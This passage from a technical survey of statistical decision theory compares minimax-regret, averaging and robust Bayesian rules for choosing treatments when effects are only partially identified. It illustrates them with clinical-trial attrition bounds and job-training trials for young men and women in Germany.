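The ex ante planner can reply that average regret is worth controlling and that a certificate does not control it. A drug regulator that publishes its approval rule in advance will apply it to many trials, and the harm from its mistakes depends on the average regret across them. If the regulator overrode the rule whenever a sample looked unusual, the published guarantee would no longer apply to its decisions.

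Opocher acknowledges that this reply is limited, because a minimax-regret guarantee applies to the procedure that produces a recommendation, not to the recommendation from the sample in hand. The model that determines the worst case is sometimes implausible, and the data may rule it out. He suggests that the planner could then recompute the worst case over the distributions that remain possible, which is close to acting on a region.

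A calculation also makes the two-study example look less damaging. If the limits of 2 and 1 are correct, the first estimate exceeds the second by 5.05 or more in at most about 7% of samples. The planner can also handle such samples by basing the decision on the first study when its estimate is above 3.95 or below −3.95, and on the second study otherwise. This change raises the largest average regret by less than 0.001. Under the model with a target effect of 1.13 and a first-study effect of 3.13, it lowers the average regret from 0.51 to 0.40. The planner also now adopts the policy after estimates of 5 and −0.05. So most of the trouble comes from insisting on the exact minimum of the largest average regret, because a planner who accepts a rule very close to the minimum can use the first study when it is informative.

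An ex ante planner can report a certificate as well, because a bound computed on a region holds however the planner chose the action.

### Averaging over what the data can reveal

Christensen and colleagues take a middle course. They separate the quantities that unlimited data would reveal, which they call P, from those that would remain unknown. In the trial, P consists of the shares of recorded successes, recorded failures and lost people, and the unknown quantity is the success rate q of the people lost. The planner averages over P and takes the worst case over the rest:

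1. Draw many values of P from a Bayesian posterior or from the bootstrap.
2. For each draw, compute the bounds on the effect and the largest regret of each action.
3. Average these regrets over the draws and choose the action with the lowest average.

In the trial the averages are about 0.08 for treating everyone and 0.12 for treating nobody, so the planner treats everyone.

The planner needs no prior for q, and a large sample overrides any prior for P. The method is also easier to apply than ex ante minimax regret. Exact minimax-regret rules usually require normal data and simple bounds, but here the planner only has to compute each action's largest regret for a given P.

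Averaging can lead to a different action from plugging in the estimates. Christensen and colleagues use 14 randomized trials of job-training programmes to decide whether to offer training to young men in Germany. They assume that the German effect can differ from each trial's effect by at most a constant times the difference in characteristics such as unemployment and economic growth. Each trial then gives a lower bound on the German effect, and the highest of the 14 is the best.

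The two highest estimates of this bound are −0.319, from an American trial, and −0.330, from a Brazilian one. The trials' standard errors average 0.034, so either bound could easily be the higher. If both had that standard error, the higher of the two would average about −0.305 over the draws, above either estimate. Mainly because of this shift, averaging over the draws favors training, while plugging in the estimates does not. For young women the highest bounds are further apart, and both methods favor training.

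The decision for the young men is close, and it shows how much this approach differs from seeking a guarantee. Averaging raises the lower bound from −0.319 to about −0.305, whereas a confidence region would lower it to allow for sampling error.

Christensen and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal in large samples by a criterion of the same mixed kind. They compare its maximum regret with that of someone who knows P, and average the difference over values of P close to the truth. Plugging in the estimates can be worse by this criterion when the bounds have kinks, as a bound does when it is the highest of several estimates. Someone who also wants protection against the worst P has no reason to accept this criterion.

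### Robust Bayesian choices before and after the data

*Robust Bayesian* planners judge each option by its worst case across a set of priors. They can choose a rule before seeing the data, picking the one with the smallest worst-case average regret, or they can wait for the data, update every prior, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected regret. The two procedures agree when there is only one prior, but *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) shows that they usually differ when a set of priors is used under partial identification.

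They assume that μ has one of two opposite values, each with probability one half, and allow any distribution for the effect within its bounds. If μ is either +0.02 or −0.02 in the earlier trial, with k = 0.10, a planner who chooses after seeing the data treats 60% of people when the estimate is positive and 40% when it is negative. These are the minimax-regret shares for μ = +0.02 and μ = −0.02, respectively.

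A planner who chooses a rule before seeing the data wants the share treated to average 60% across samples when μ is +0.02. The estimate has the wrong sign in about 7% of those samples, so treating 60% after a positive estimate and 40% after a negative one gives an average of only 58.6%. Treating 61.7% and 38.3% instead raises the average to 60%. Many other rules also give the right averages, including versions of Stoye's rule and the least randomizing rule.

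When the planner can divide the population, the two procedures agree only if learning μ would determine the sign of the effect. When the planner must treat everyone or nobody, they also agree in some cases where the bounds are not too wide relative to the information in the data.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the order of moves in Wald's game. Nature picks a prior before the sample is drawn in the ex ante game, and after seeing the sample in the ex post game. The ex ante order is more realistic for most treatment decisions, because the outcomes of people lost to follow-up in a trial don't depend on which sample the planner drew. The ex post order suits a planner facing an opponent who moves last, such as the supplier in the earlier example.

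The ex post problem is usually easier to solve, but its solution can be poor by Wald's standard. If μ were +0.30, the effect would be between 0.20 and 0.40. The ex post planner would still leave 40% of people on the old treatment, with a regret of up to 0.16, because the prior allowed only two values of μ. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues chose that prior for convenience. A richer prior might avoid the problem, but they leave more general sets of priors to future work.

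### Large samples without exact normality

The exact ex ante rules assume normal estimates with a known standard error, which real data satisfy only approximately. Econometricians usually justify such an approximation by letting the sample grow. But under partial identification, if k stays fixed while σ shrinks to zero, sampling error no longer matters in the limit, and too many different rules count as optimal.

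Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, instead let k shrink in proportion to σ, so that the balance between the two kinds of uncertainty stays the same. They assume this only to get an approximation that resembles the planner's actual problem, not because they think larger trials lose fewer people. They also center the approximation on the hardest case, the data distribution that would give the largest regret to a planner who knew the identified set. In a trial that loses 20% of its participants, the effect in this case could be anything from −0.10 to +0.10.

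The limit is then the problem with normal data, and a planner who inserts good estimates into that problem's solution gets an approximately minimax-regret rule. The result extends to some problems with kinked bounds and some with asymmetric bounds. Unlike Christensen and colleagues, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye keep the original regret and its worst case over P, but they must specify where to center the approximation.

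They recommend the method when sampling error and missing knowledge are of similar importance. If the sample is so large that sampling error hardly matters, they advise plugging the estimated bounds into the fractional formula. This applies to the original trial, where k is more than seven times σ and the planner treats 60% of people. If a trial with fewer than about 3,500 participants lost only 2% of them, the planner would treat everyone or nobody, depending on the sign of the estimated midpoint. In a larger trial with the same loss and an estimate close to zero, the planner would divide the population.
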